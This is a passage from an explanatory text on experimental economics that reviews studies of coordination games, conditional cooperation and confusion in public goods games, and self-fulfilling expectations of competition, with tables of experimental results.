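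Brandts and Cooper compare their firms with Continental Airlines in the mid-1990s, which introduced a company-wide bonus for punctual arrivals. One late crew could delay many other flights, so an employee's effort achieved little unless colleagues elsewhere also worked to keep flights on time. The company recovered, but other things changed there too, so this case alone cannot show whether the bonus was responsible.

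### Growing a group from a pair

Since pairs usually coordinate well, a large group might coordinate well too if it starts as a pair. Weber tested this with groups that grew from 2 to 12 people over 22 rounds, nearly always one person at a time. They played Van Huyck's minimum-effort game with every payoff 40 cents lower. In nine sessions, newcomers had seen the lowest effort in every earlier round, and everyone knew this. In three others, newcomers waited in another room and knew none of the earlier results. Five other groups had 12 members from the start.

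| | Number of groups | Lowest effort in the fourth round with 12 members |
|---|---|---|
| Grown, newcomers informed | 9 | 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Grown, newcomers uninformed | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 12 members from the start | 5 | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The one exception among the groups that started large also fell to 1 later. Some groups that grew by adding informed newcomers therefore stayed above 1, which no group that started large had managed, though this growth failed almost as often as it worked. If each session counts as one observation, the differences are only weakly significant (p is about 0.1 or slightly below).

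The uninformed groups had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. In each group, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 in their first round, so no single person caused the fall. The original pair knew how well it had been doing, but that knowledge didn't help once people without it joined.

Weber's successful groups played only four or five rounds at full size, and in several the minimum dropped in the last round or two. He attributes the drop to people changing their behaviour as the experiment ended. The results give little evidence of how a large group would fare over a long period or after a shock.

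In one group, the minimum effort had fallen by 1 when earlier members joined, so people came to expect the same drop each time the group grew and lowered their efforts in advance. In a related experiment, Weber let one participant in each group act as manager and decide how fast to expand. All four managers expanded too quickly at first. Two started again more slowly, and their groups reached 12 members with minimum efforts of 6 and 7.

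How fast a group grows also matters in public goods games, where members may free ride even when they are sure others will cooperate. *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry* (Ranehill, Schneider and Weber, 2014) found more cooperation when groups grew slowly than when they grew fast, and both old and new members were better off with slow growth.

### Choosing partners

In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016) let people playing a minimum-effort game choose whom to interact with. Groups with this choice reached the highest effort, and their members' welfare was about 50% higher than in groups without it.

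Exclusion produced the improvement. Riedl and colleagues found that, in the early rounds, people who chose high efforts refused to deal with those who chose low ones, and the excluded people then raised their efforts. The theory of partner choice predicts that cooperators will find each other, but here they also changed the behaviour of the people they excluded. The result held in much larger groups. It also held, though perhaps for a different reason, when exclusion made no material difference to the excluded person, so lost income cannot be the only reason people improved.

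These experiments compare groups whose members can freely choose their partners with groups whose members can't. Unlike the bonus experiments, which show whether high effort survives the loss of the bonus, they don't show whether it would survive if members lost that choice.

People can also sort themselves by leaving one group and joining another. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave groups and let groups merge in a game where larger groups could earn more. Most communities ended up with large groups that reached the best outcome. Small founding groups set a standard of full effort, did not overreact to occasional dips, and eventually won over the doubters.

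### When change has a price

In all these games, people could change their effort between rounds without paying to do so. Outside the laboratory, they may have to buy equipment or retrain first. Suppose that switching between stag and hare in Skyrms's game reduces a hunter's payoff by 0.4 and only one more hunt is left. A hare hunter then switches to stag only if he is more than 85% sure that his partner will hunt stag, and a stag hunter switches to hare only if he is less than 65% sure. Between those levels, a hunter repeats what he did last time. If ten hunts remain and he expects his partner's behaviour to stay the same, the reduction is only 0.04 per hunt and the range shrinks to between 74% and 76%.

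Experiments on switching costs are rare. Ballard and Boosey, in *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, studied a problem in which two players each use one of two technical platforms. Two of the four combinations work equally well and the other two fail, but neither player knows which are which. If the current combination fails, exactly one player should switch, and each would rather the other paid to do so.

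When a working combination always succeeded, people who knew that theirs had failed switched less often as the cost of switching rose, by about as much as theory predicts. When a working combination could also fail by chance, pairs took longer to coordinate, and a run of failures sometimes led them to abandon a combination that they knew worked. The two working combinations are equally good, so the experiment does not test whether people stay in an inferior equilibrium. It does show an obstacle that assurance alone would not remove, because a player who is confident that his partner will switch has a reason not to switch himself.

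### How common is failure?

The early experiments led many economists to think that groups usually miss the best equilibrium. Devetag and Ortmann quote Camerer's conclusion that "coordination failure is common" and argue instead that it is "likely to be the exception rather than the rule". They list many changes that help groups coordinate in the laboratory, including better payoffs for success, smaller groups, lasting partners, more rounds, information about others' choices, slow growth and talk before play. They argue that most of these changes make experiments more like ordinary life, where people can usually talk, watch each other and try again.

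Their survey makes a good case that failure isn't inevitable. Whether large groups collapse in the minimum-effort game depends on unusually harsh conditions, in which a single member can ruin the result and nobody can speak or leave. Later experiments by Riedl and Yang and their colleagues strengthen the argument, since both relaxed those conditions and found that large groups could succeed.

Experimenters choose which conditions to study, so the number of ways they have found to produce success doesn't tell us how many groups outside the laboratory have those conditions, or how often such groups fail. Devetag and Ortmann acknowledge that their survey cannot settle how often groups fail, and that few experimenters have matched their payoffs to real situations. Some of the remedies are also unreliable. Four of Weber's nine carefully grown groups ended at the bottom, and he notes that large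 groups can find coordination difficult even when they are allowed to communicate.

The large firms and communities we see are also a selected sample. A business whose founders never managed to work together probably stayed small or closed, and a project that everyone expected to fail may never have started. Looking only at surviving groups would make coordination seem easier than it is.

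## Whether people are conditional cooperators or confused

Although each player in a public goods game earns the most by giving nothing, the game can work as an assurance game if enough people want to match what others give. Many experiments suggest that more than half of people do. Critics reply that many of these people misunderstand the game and give because they think it will earn them more.

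Whether people are conditional cooperators or confused affects how long cooperation can last. Conditional cooperators who value matching for its own sake need only assurance that others will give to keep giving themselves, but people who are mistaken about the payoffs may stop once they notice that giving costs them money.

### The contribution table

A person who gives nothing may be selfish, or he may want to match the others and expect them to give nothing. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, separated these possibilities by asking people what they would do in each case. Their 44 participants, students at the University of Zurich, played once in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project, and earned

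20 − own contribution + 0.4 × the group's total contribution.

A contributed token therefore costs the giver 0.6 and brings each of the other three 0.4. Before playing, everyone correctly answered ten questions about these payoffs.

Each participant then made two decisions. They first chose an ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would give. They then filled in a contribution table with 21 entries, one for each average amount the other three might give, from 0 to 20. The entries below are invented, but each row follows a pattern that appeared in the experiment.

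| Others' average contribution | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matcher gives | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Partial matcher gives | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Free rider gives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Hump-shaped" contributor gives | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

At the end, a participant rolled a four-sided die to pick one member of each group. That member's table determined his contribution, while the other three contributed the amounts they had chosen in their first decision. Suppose those amounts are 4, 6 and 8, and the die picks the partial matcher. The average is 6, so he gives 5 and the total is 23. He earns 20 − 5 + 9.2 = 24.2. If he had entered 0 for that average, he would have earned 27.2.

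Any entry could count, so people had a reason to take all of them seriously. A selfish person who understands the game should enter 0 everywhere. Because everyone played only once, nobody could gain from a reputation for generosity.

### How common each type is

Half of the participants gave more as the others' average rose, and 30% entered 0 throughout. In 2018, Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Earlier studies had not always sorted people by the same criteria, so they tightened the definitions, and found that the original results largely held. The average shares come from Allen, Karachiwalla and Rakshit (2025), in *Are Poor People Conditionally Cooperative?*

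| Type | Fischbacher and colleagues | Thöni and Volk |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 50% | 61% |
| Free rider | 30% | 19% |
| Hump-shaped | 14% | 10% |
| Always gives the same positive amount | 2% | 4% |
| No clear pattern | 5% | 6% |

"Conditional cooperator" is a generous label for some of these people. In the original experiment, only four of the 22 matched the others exactly, and only 12% of the group's entries were above the others' average. In *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game*, Schäffer, Král and Kun (2025) argue that someone who consistently gives less than the others should not count as a cooperator. They collected tables from 265 unpaid participants in Hungary. By the original definition, 80% were conditional cooperators, but only 43% matched exactly. Another 14%, whom Schäffer and colleagues call "conditional free riders",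 varied their contributions but never gave more than the others' average.

People who closely match others seem to be a minority in paid experiments too. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) report in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* that 39% of participants in earlier studies matched the others one for one, or nearly so.

### Cooperating with computers

Someone who gives out of concern for other people has no reason to give to a computer. Yet Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that 72 people playing with computers divided into the same types as people playing with each other. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, repeated the test with 845 people. Each filled in the table twice, once for a group with three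 other people and once for one with three computers. The instructions explained that the computers would give random amounts and that only the participant would earn anything.

| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average entry in the table | 6.8 tokens | 6.0 tokens |

A person who understands the payoffs and cares about fairness should cooperate conditionally with people and give nothing to computers. Only 7% of participants did this, while 65% cooperated conditionally with both.

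Burton-Chellew and colleagues think confusion explains at least part of this result. Earlier research had found that many players mistake the public goods game for a stag hunt. These players believe their most profitable contribution depends on what the others give, so they match the others to make money. They think they are in an assurance game, although they care only about their own income.

The table may encourage the mistake, since people could take 21 empty boxes as a sign that their answers should differ. Some participants saw boxes already filled in with numbers they could change. When playing with computers, 30% ended up as free riders if every box started at 0, but only one person in 64 did if every box started at 20.

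Another explanation is that people match computers out of habit, after a lifetime of matching other people. Burton-Chellew and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that people could also misapply the habit in a single game with strangers, in which case the experiment would still not reveal what people want. Even so, a habit of matching could make many everyday dilemmas work like assurance games. Most participants also distinguished somewhat between people and computers. Of those who gave anything to people, only 24% filled in both tables identically.

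### Separating the motives

In *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2022) investigated why people match others' contributions by removing one possible motive at a time. Participants filled in four contribution tables. Every group member was a person, so participants had no reason to wonder who would receive a computer's earnings.

| What the table responded to | Motives that could still lead to matching |
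|---|---|
| What the other members chose to give | Reciprocity, conformity, inequality aversion, confusion |
| Amounts chosen by outsiders, which the other members then had to give | Conformity, inequality aversion, confusion |
| Random amounts that the other members had to give | Inequality aversion, confusion |
| Random numbers unrelated to what anyone gave | Confusion |

In the second version, the other members had not chosen their contributions, so there was no kindness to return. In the third, nobody had chosen the amounts, so there was no behaviour to imitate, but unequal earnings could still matter because the other members really gave those amounts. In the fourth, the numbers were unrelated to anyone's earnings. "Confusion" here includes anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a decision.

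About two thirds of the matching remained in the fourth version. Inequality aversion accounted for about a quarter, conformity for a tenth and reciprocity for almost nothing. When different people completed the first and last versions, confusion accounted for 59% of the matching, or 45% among those who had shown a strong understanding of the instructions. Katuščák and Miklánek had tried to prevent confusion by giving participants a simulator that showed how each contribution changed everyone's earnings.

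By these estimates, between a third and just over half of the matching came from motives other than confusion. Among those motives, the results favour Fehr and Schmidt's explanation of assurance preferences, that people dislike inequality, over Rabin's, that they want to return kindness. The exact shares are less certain, because the calculation assumes that the effects of the motives add up. The experiment also used a return of 0.75 per token instead of 0.4, to make conditional cooperation more common. In an earlier experiment, Nicholas Bardsley and Rupert Sausgruber attributed two thirds of the effect to reciprocity and one third to conformity, but they did not separate out inequality aversion or confusion.

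Fallucchi and colleagues looked for confusion differently, by creating games in which matching what others give sometimes hurts everyone. In one game, each extra token a player keeps is worth less than the one before, so he earns the most by giving 7, whatever the others give. If the others give 2 each, matching them instead of giving 7 costs him £0.75 and each of them £2. If they give 12 each, matching them still costs him £0.75, but each of them gains £2.

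In two further games, the most profitable contribution depended on the others' average contribution. As the others gave more, it fell from 9 to 4 in one game and rose from 4 to 11 in the other. Participants also played the ordinary public goods game, in which about a quarter matched the others' average one for one or nearly so. In the other games, most of these participants matched only when doing so raised the group's earnings, and otherwise chose the contribution that earned them the most.

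Confused people seem unlikely to do this. Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that most close matchers understand the incentives and follow a norm of cooperation. But their conclusion applies to a quarter of participants, while Katuščák and Miklánek averaged everyone's responses. They could both be right if confusion is rare among close matchers and common among people who match only in part.

### Explaining the game better

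If people match others' contributions mostly because they are confused, telling them how to earn the most should reduce the matching. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies maximise their own income and the group's income. This had no statistically significant effect on contribution tables, or on contributions and beliefs in a repeated game.

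Wang, Li and Wang (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, let people play only after they answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Participants gave more to people than to computers, and the mix of player types differed between the two. Wang and colleagues also asked how much a player should give to earn the most if the others gave 30 in total, and no more than 4% got this wrong.

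In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed to another question that Wang and colleagues had taken from the 2016 study. Participants were asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others give. In Wang's second experiment, 74% got it wrong, although they had passed the quiz. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people think their own choice can influence the others within the same round. They also cite an experiment in which about 40% of 2,042 people got a similar question wrong.

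Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), two of the researchers behind that larger experiment, raise further objections in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*. They note that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with less instruction and so could not show that instruction had reduced confusion. Participants in the Wang study also still gave substantial amounts to computers.

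How many people count as confused therefore depends heavily on the question they are asked. Someone may know that giving nothing earns the most in one case and still believe that the most profitable amount depends on how much others give. The evidence suggests that such mistakes are common, but they don't explain why people give more to other people than to computers.

Donations outside the laboratory avoid this problem, because a donor can hardly expect to make a profit. *Conditional Cooperation* (Gächter, 2007) describes a field experiment by Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier on donations to two student funds at the University of Zurich. Students who read that 64% of others had donated in the past were more likely to donate than those who read that 46% had. In a New Zealand museum, visitors gave more when the transparent donation box already contained money. These people may have wanted to do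 their share, or they may have taken other people's donations as a sign that the cause was good.

### Different payoffs, groups and places

Even people who understand the game may be conditional cooperators at one set of payoffs and free riders at another. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, tested this with eight prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. Participants, including 138 online workers and 152 students at the University of Nottingham, stated how they would respond as second mover to cooperation and to defection.

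Mutual cooperation always paid each player 500. The payoff for defecting on a cooperator, T, was 600 or 800, and the payoff for cooperating alone, S, ranged from 20 to 180. Among the online workers, 27% to 48% cooperated only with a cooperator, depending on the game, and the students' results were almost the same. In both groups, more than 70% changed their strategy at least once. They cooperated conditionally more often when they had less to gain by defecting and when defecting would hurt the first mover more.

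Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts the same pattern. A person who dislikes being ahead cooperates with a cooperator if his guilt, β, is at least (T − R)/(T − S). Depending on S, this minimum is between 0.17 and 0.24 when T is 600, and between 0.38 and 0.48 when T is 800. Someone with a β of 0.3 is therefore in an assurance game when T is 600, if his partner feels the same, and in a prisoner's dilemma when T is 800.

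Selfish people who sometimes make mistakes could produce a similar pattern, because they would err more often when an error cost them less. Baader and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 64 games, enough to estimate each person's concern for the other player separately from his errors. In that experiment, 66% of second movers showed a clearly positive concern for the other player's payoff. Another 12% always answered cooperation with the choice that paid them the most, and 6% always cooperated in return.

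People are somewhat more consistent when the payoffs stay the same. Baader and colleagues cite a study by Stefan Volk and others that measured participants three times over five months. Half of them used the same strategy every time, and 71% of that half were conditional cooperators.

Group size seems to matter less than payoffs do. In *Conditional cooperation and group size*, Li and Noussair (2023) had the same people fill in contribution tables for groups of different sizes and found a similar share of conditional cooperators in each. Participants also correctly expected others to be more cooperative in larger groups. Large groups do much worse in the minimum-effort game, where a single low effort can ruin the result for everyone, whereas a person who gives nothing in a public goods game withholds only his own contribution.

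Nearly all of these experiments took place in laboratories or online in rich countries. Allen and colleagues instead interviewed 1,248 households in rural Mozambique about a new school meals programme. Each respondent received 100 meticais (about $1.55) and said how much they would donate if none of seven other households in the community donated, if one did, and so on up to all seven. A coin flip decided whether these answers or an unconditional donation would count.

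By the standard definitions, 57% of respondents fit none of the types. Only 16% were conditional cooperators, and fewer than 1% were free riders. The most common pattern, found in 30%, was to give less as more of the others gave. When the interviewers asked about volunteering to help with the meals, 35% offered less as more of the others volunteered.

A person who responds this way makes choices more like those in chicken, where each player wants to do the opposite of the other, so he is not in an assurance game. The programme may have encouraged this response because it needed donations for small purchases such as soap, and once others have paid for the soap, another donation may do less good. But in the laboratory game, every token is worth the same however many others give.

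The procedure also differed. Respondents heard how many households would give, but not how much, and they gave their answers to an interviewer instead of filling in a table on a screen. Allen and colleagues cannot rule out that the procedure affected the results, but they doubt it explains the whole difference. Conditional cooperation was slightly more common among people who saw their community as close-knit (19%) than among the rest (15%).

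### Why contributions decline

In most repeated public goods games, people give a fair amount at first and then less and less. This can happen even if most of them are conditional cooperators. Suppose 30% of a large group always give nothing and everyone else gives 90% of the previous round's average. Each new average is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 times the last. The first column of results shows the averages for a starting value of 20 tokens.

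| Round | 30% give nothing, the rest give 90% of the last average | Everyone gives 90% | 30% give nothing, the rest match exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 18 | 14 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 14.6 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 7.7 | 0.8 |

Under these rules, contributions hold steady only if there are no free riders and everyone matches in full, because either free riding or partial matching can cause a decline on its own.

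Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested which matters more in practice. They had 140 people fill in contribution tables and play ten rounds in groups that changed each round. Based on the tables, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. Average contributions fell from about 8 tokens to about 2 over the ten rounds.

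In each round, participants also guessed what the others would give. Fischbacher and Gächter found that people revised these guesses gradually, moving roughly two fifths of the way from their previous guess towards what the others had just given. Simulated players who formed beliefs this way and matched them exactly kept contributions level, so growing pessimism alone did not cause the decline. When the simulation instead took account of people's actual tables, contributions fell much as they had in the experiment. They fell almost as closely in line with the data when every simulated player had the same average table:

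contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average.

Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that partial matching is enough to bring contributions down and that free riders only speed up the decline. This conclusion holds even if the free riders' zeros are removed from the average table. The remaining 77% of participants would have an average table of about 1.24 + 0.55 × others' average, and if they followed it, contributions would still fall from 8 tokens to just under 3.

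The rival explanation is that people learn from their own earnings that giving doesn't pay. Burton-Chellew and West compared the two explanations in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, using data from 237 published games, and found that learning from earnings better fitted how fast giving declined.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, directly tested whether people are conditional cooperators or confused. In their experiment, 616 people played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. After each round, some groups saw what the others had given, some saw only their own earnings, some saw both and some saw neither. Contributions fell fastest when people saw their earnings. Seeing what others had given made little or no difference.

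The most telling comparison is between the groups that saw only contributions and those that also saw earnings. Someone who understands the game can calculate his earnings from the contributions, so showing them to him should not change what he gives. Yet contributions fell faster in the groups that saw both. The groups that saw only their earnings are harder to interpret, because a player who gave 10 and earned 22 can work out that the others gave 20 in total, and he may be reacting to that.

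Other findings are difficult to explain by learning alone. Fischbacher and Gächter point to a 1988 experiment by James Andreoni in which cooperation recovered when the game restarted. People who had learned that giving doesn't pay would have had no reason to start giving again. In Fischbacher and Gächter's own experiment, half of the sessions began with the tables and half with the ten rounds of play. Experience made no clear difference to how people filled in the tables, with 18 free riders among those who had already played and 14 among those who had not. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, also found that simple learning could not produce the changes in contributions that economists usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

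Learning and disappointment with others probably both contribute to the decline. They are hard to tell apart in an ordinary experiment, because players with less generous partners also earn less.

### Groups of like-minded people

If free riders and partial matchers drag contributions down, a group of more cooperative people should do better. Gächter describes a test of this that he and Christian Thöni published in 2005. Their 105 participants first played a public goods game once, in groups of three. The experimenters then put the three highest contributors together, the next three together, and so on. Participants learned about the regrouping only after the first game, so nobody could have given more just to get into a better group. They saw what their new partners had given in the first game, then played ten rounds with them.

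The top third of groups cooperated almost fully until the second-to-last round. The middle third followed a similar pattern at a lower level. The lowest third consisted mostly of people who had given nothing in the first game, but even they cooperated somewhat before their contributions dropped to zero at the end.

Some groups would have done well without sorting, so Gächter and Thöni compared the top third of their sorted groups with the most cooperative third of randomly formed groups. The sorted groups still gave significantly more. Other experimenters found that regrouping people by their contributions made a difference even when participants did not know about the regrouping.

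The random groups also gave a good deal until the eighth round, so sorting was not the only thing that kept contributions up. Unlike the participants in Fischbacher and Gächter's ten rounds, these people stayed with the same partners, so even a selfish person could gain by encouraging the others to give. That probably explains the cooperation among the lowest third, who also knew they had no generous partners to exploit.

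Some people in the top groups may have given a lot in the first game because they thought they would earn more by doing so. This mistake could last if everyone gave everything, because nobody would see what a player earned by giving less. But a player who believed that giving was profitable would have had no reason to stop near the end of the game. The late fall in contributions suggests that at least some members knew all along that they could earn more by giving less.

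## Whether expecting competition brings it about

People may defect because they doubt that others will cooperate or because they want to come out ahead. Good evidence that others will cooperate should persuade only the doubters to cooperate.

Someone who expects competition may start competing, provoke his partner into competing too, and take the partner's response as evidence that he was right.

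### How competitors come to believe that everyone competes

The psychologists Kelley and Stahelski (1970), in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, argued that competitive people bring about the competition they expect. They inferred from earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments that cooperators expect to meet both cooperative and competitive people, while competitors expect nearly everyone to compete. Psychologists call this the triangle hypothesis because, on a chart of people's own orientation against the orientations they expect in others, the expectations are spread out among cooperators and narrow to a point among competitors.

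Kelley and Stahelski traced the difference to what each kind of player sees. Suppose 80% of people start by cooperating and then copy their partner's last choice, 20% always defect, and each pair plays ten rounds. A copier's partners defect in 20% of rounds, because four out of five cooperate throughout. A defector's partners defect in 92% of rounds, because even the copiers defect from the second round on. Both players remember correctly how people treated them. The defector could learn more from the first rounds, in which 80% of his partners cooperated, but he would have to notice that his own defection led those partners to defect.

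Doubt alone can lead stag hunters into the same trap. Suppose two hunters with Skyrms's payoffs (R = 4, S = 0, T = P = 3) are both hunting hare with ten rounds left, and each would copy the other if he switched. A hunter who tries the stag once gets 0 instead of 3. If his partner then copies him, he gets 4 instead of 3 in each of the nine remaining rounds and ends up 6 ahead. Trying is worthwhile if he thinks there is at least a one in three chance that his partner will copy him. If both hunters think the chance is lower, they hunt hare for all ten rounds, and each takes the other's caution as proof that the other would never have hunted stag.

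Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, describe Kelley and Stahelski's evidence as correlational. They also mention an objection by Dale Miller and John Holmes, that the effect may depend on the particular prisoner's dilemma Kelley and Stahelski used. The objection is plausible because players in a prisoner's dilemma can protect themselves only by making the same choice a competitor would, so a frightened cooperator cannot show that he isn't competing.

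Schlenker and Goldman (1978), in *Cooperators and Competitors in Conflict*, tested the hypothesis with 158 people, whose payoffs encouraged either cooperation or competition. The results mostly supported it. Noncooperators expected competition and failed to recognise cooperative opponents, while cooperators judged opponents by what they did. In mixed pairs, however, both players, not only the cooperator, came to behave more like their opponent.

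Another test went against the hypothesis. Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981), in *Role enactment versus typology*, asked whether competitors who agreed to play a cooperator would come to see others as cooperators do. Among 784 students, the role a person was playing explained his view of others better than his personality type did. Hagenbach and Kranton (2023), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Motivated Social Perceptions*, similarly found that people who competed for a bonus reported having fewer traits in common with their counterparts than people who worked cooperatively did, even though accurate reports earned them money.

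Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024) note in *Wherefore art thou competitors* that people tend to project their own orientation onto others and so overestimate how common it is. This may partly explain why competitors expect competition. They are the smallest group, so projection misleads them the most, even if they have never provoked anyone. The correlation between competing and expecting competition therefore cannot show by itself which causes the other. To find out, experimenters have to change what people expect.

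### Treating a stranger as hostile

Snyder and Swann ran their experiment with 108 male students at the University of Minnesota, in groups of three strangers. Two members of each group competed in a test of reaction time. They took turns controlling a "noise weapon" that could distract the opponent at any of six levels, from inoffensive to very irritating.

Before the game, one player read a self-description that he thought his opponent had written, but which Snyder and Swann had made up. One version described an insensitive, cruel and competitive man who loved contact sports, and the other a kind and cooperative man who liked poetry and sailing. Of the players who expected a hostile opponent, 61% chose noise from the upper half of the range on average, compared with 28% of those who expected a gentle one. One player explained afterwards, "Aggressive people play hard. I was just playing his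 game."

The opponents, who knew nothing of these descriptions, treated the other players as they were treated. Each opponent then played a second game against the third student, who had no expectations about him. The experimenters had encouraged some opponents to think their use of noise reflected their own personality, and others to think it reflected how the other player treated them. The table gives the average noise level the opponents chose.

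| | First player expected hostility | First player expected gentleness |
|---|---|---|
| First game, noise attributed to personality | 4.12 | 3.17 |
| First game, noise attributed to the other player | 3.92 | 3.02 |
| Second game, noise attributed to personality | 4.30 | 2.70 |
| Second game, noise attributed to the other player | 3.35 | 3.77 |

In the first game, the false description raised the noise by about one level, regardless of which explanation the experimenters had encouraged. In the second, the difference lasted only among men who had been led to see their behaviour as part of their character. These men had the weapon first, so they were loud or quiet before the new players had done anything to them. The new players judged the loud men to be aggressive people.

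The experiment is good evidence that a mistaken expectation can create the hostility it predicts. It is weaker evidence about how long the effect lasts, because each of the four conditions had only nine opponents and Snyder and Swann did not check whether the men had accepted the explanation offered to them. The task was also a contest from the start. Two players who both kept quiet suffered less noise, but they earned no joint reward like the stag in a stag hunt.

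### Changing beliefs in an assurance game

Jansson and Eriksson (2015), in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, changed people's expectations in a true stag hunt. Two cooperators received 150 Swedish kronor each, a lone cooperator received nothing, and a defector always received 100, so the threshold belief p* was 2/3. In one experiment, 104 students in Stockholm played under the label "high trust" or "low trust" and later switched to the other. The instructions said that the labels were arbitrary. The students played each game with a different partner and saw no results until the end.

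| What both players knew | Cooperated |
|---|---|
| No labels | 56% |
| Partner's label was "high trust" | 67% |
| Partner's label was "low trust" | 27% |
| Player's own label was "high trust" | 59% |
| Player's own label was "low trust" | 25% |

In the last four rows, only one player's label was common knowledge. A partner's label matters if people assume that a trusting partner will expect cooperation and therefore cooperate. A player's own label matters less directly. If his partner believes that he is trusting, the partner has more reason to cooperate, which gives the player more reason to cooperate too.

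The low label halved cooperation, while the high label raised it only slightly. Defecting paid 100 kronor. Partners cooperated with a player known as a high truster 67% of the time, just enough for cooperating to pay him the same. He cooperated only 59% of the time, so cooperating with him was worth about 89 kronor.

Students who saw the label change between games might have taken it as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. Comparing different students in the first games, before the label changed, gave similar results, but the label could still have served as a hint. The large effect of a label that people knew to be meaningless is easier to understand if they used it as a focal point.

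In another experiment, with 234 students, Jansson and Eriksson based the labels on a questionnaire about trust in people generally. When partners did not know a student's label, or the student could not tell whether they did, high trusters cooperated 49% of the time and low trusters 43%. When both players knew the label, the figures were 52% and 31%, which suggests that a reputation for being trusting affected cooperation more than actually being trusting did.

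In *Which Expectations to Follow*, Neumann, Bengart and Vogt (2023) measured beliefs instead of changing them. They analysed the choices of 142 people in Magdeburg who played a stag hunt with a threshold of 0.65, and 83% cooperated. The typical cooperator thought there was a 90% chance that his partner would cooperate, while the typical defector thought the chance was 40%, which is below the threshold. For most defectors, defecting was therefore the best reply to what they believed, and a wish to win isn't needed to explain their choice.

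The players also estimated what their partner expected them to choose. These estimates predicted the players' own choices somewhat better than their beliefs about what the partner would choose did, but the two were so closely correlated (0.81) that the experiment could hardly separate their effects. Some people may also have chosen first and then stated beliefs that justified the choice. Neumann and colleagues varied the order of the tasks to check for this and found only weak signs of it.

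People do not always underestimate how much others will cooperate. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) compared four single-round prisoner's dilemmas that differed only in the payoff from mutual cooperation. As that payoff rose, cooperation rose from 23% to 60%, and people's estimates of the cooperation rate closely tracked the increase. An expectation can be self-fulfilling and still depend on the payoffs, because everyone can see when the payoffs give others more reason to cooperate.

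### What a game's name changes

The name of a game can change players' expectations without changing the payoffs. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play the same repeated prisoner's dilemma as either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". At the start, about two thirds cooperated in the "Community Game" and about one third in the "Wall Street Game". People who knew the students had tried to predict who would cooperate, with little success.

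A game's name could increase cooperation by making people want to cooperate or by making them expect that others will. In *Social Framing Effects* (2012), Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and two colleagues separated these explanations. They also found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game" when both players chose at the same time. The difference disappeared when only one player controlled his choice, and when one player could see the other's move before choosing. If the name made people want to cooperate, it should have worked in those versions too. Ellingsen and his colleagues concluded that names mainly affect what players expect others to do.

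Beliefs can matter in a prisoner's dilemma when people care about one another. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) explains when they do by comparing two temptations to defect: greed, the gain T − R from defecting on a cooperator, and fear, the loss P − S from cooperating with a defector. If fear outweighs greed and players do not know how altruistic their partners are, expecting cooperation and expecting defection can both be self-fulfilling.

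Suppose T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and a player values each unit his partner receives at w units of his own. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers his own payoff by 1 and raises his partner's from 0 to 3, so he will do it if w is at least 1/3. Cooperating with a defector lowers his payoff by 2 and raises his partner's only from 2 to 4, so he will do it only if w is at least 1. A player whose w is between 1/3 and 1 is playing an assurance game, and may well look to the game's name for a clue to what his partner will do. In Skyrms's dilemma, where S is 1, greed and fear are equal because defecting gains a player 1 whatever his partner does, so an altruist's choice does not depend on what he expects.

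This kind of cooperation is fragile. In the same model, a player who doubts his estimate of his partner's altruism may defect even when the estimate is correct and would justify cooperating.

### Attacking out of fear

Unlike a hare hunter, an attacker sets out to harm the other player, but both can act out of fear. Snyder and Swann imagine a player with the noise weapon reasoning that it is "better to get to him before he gets to me".

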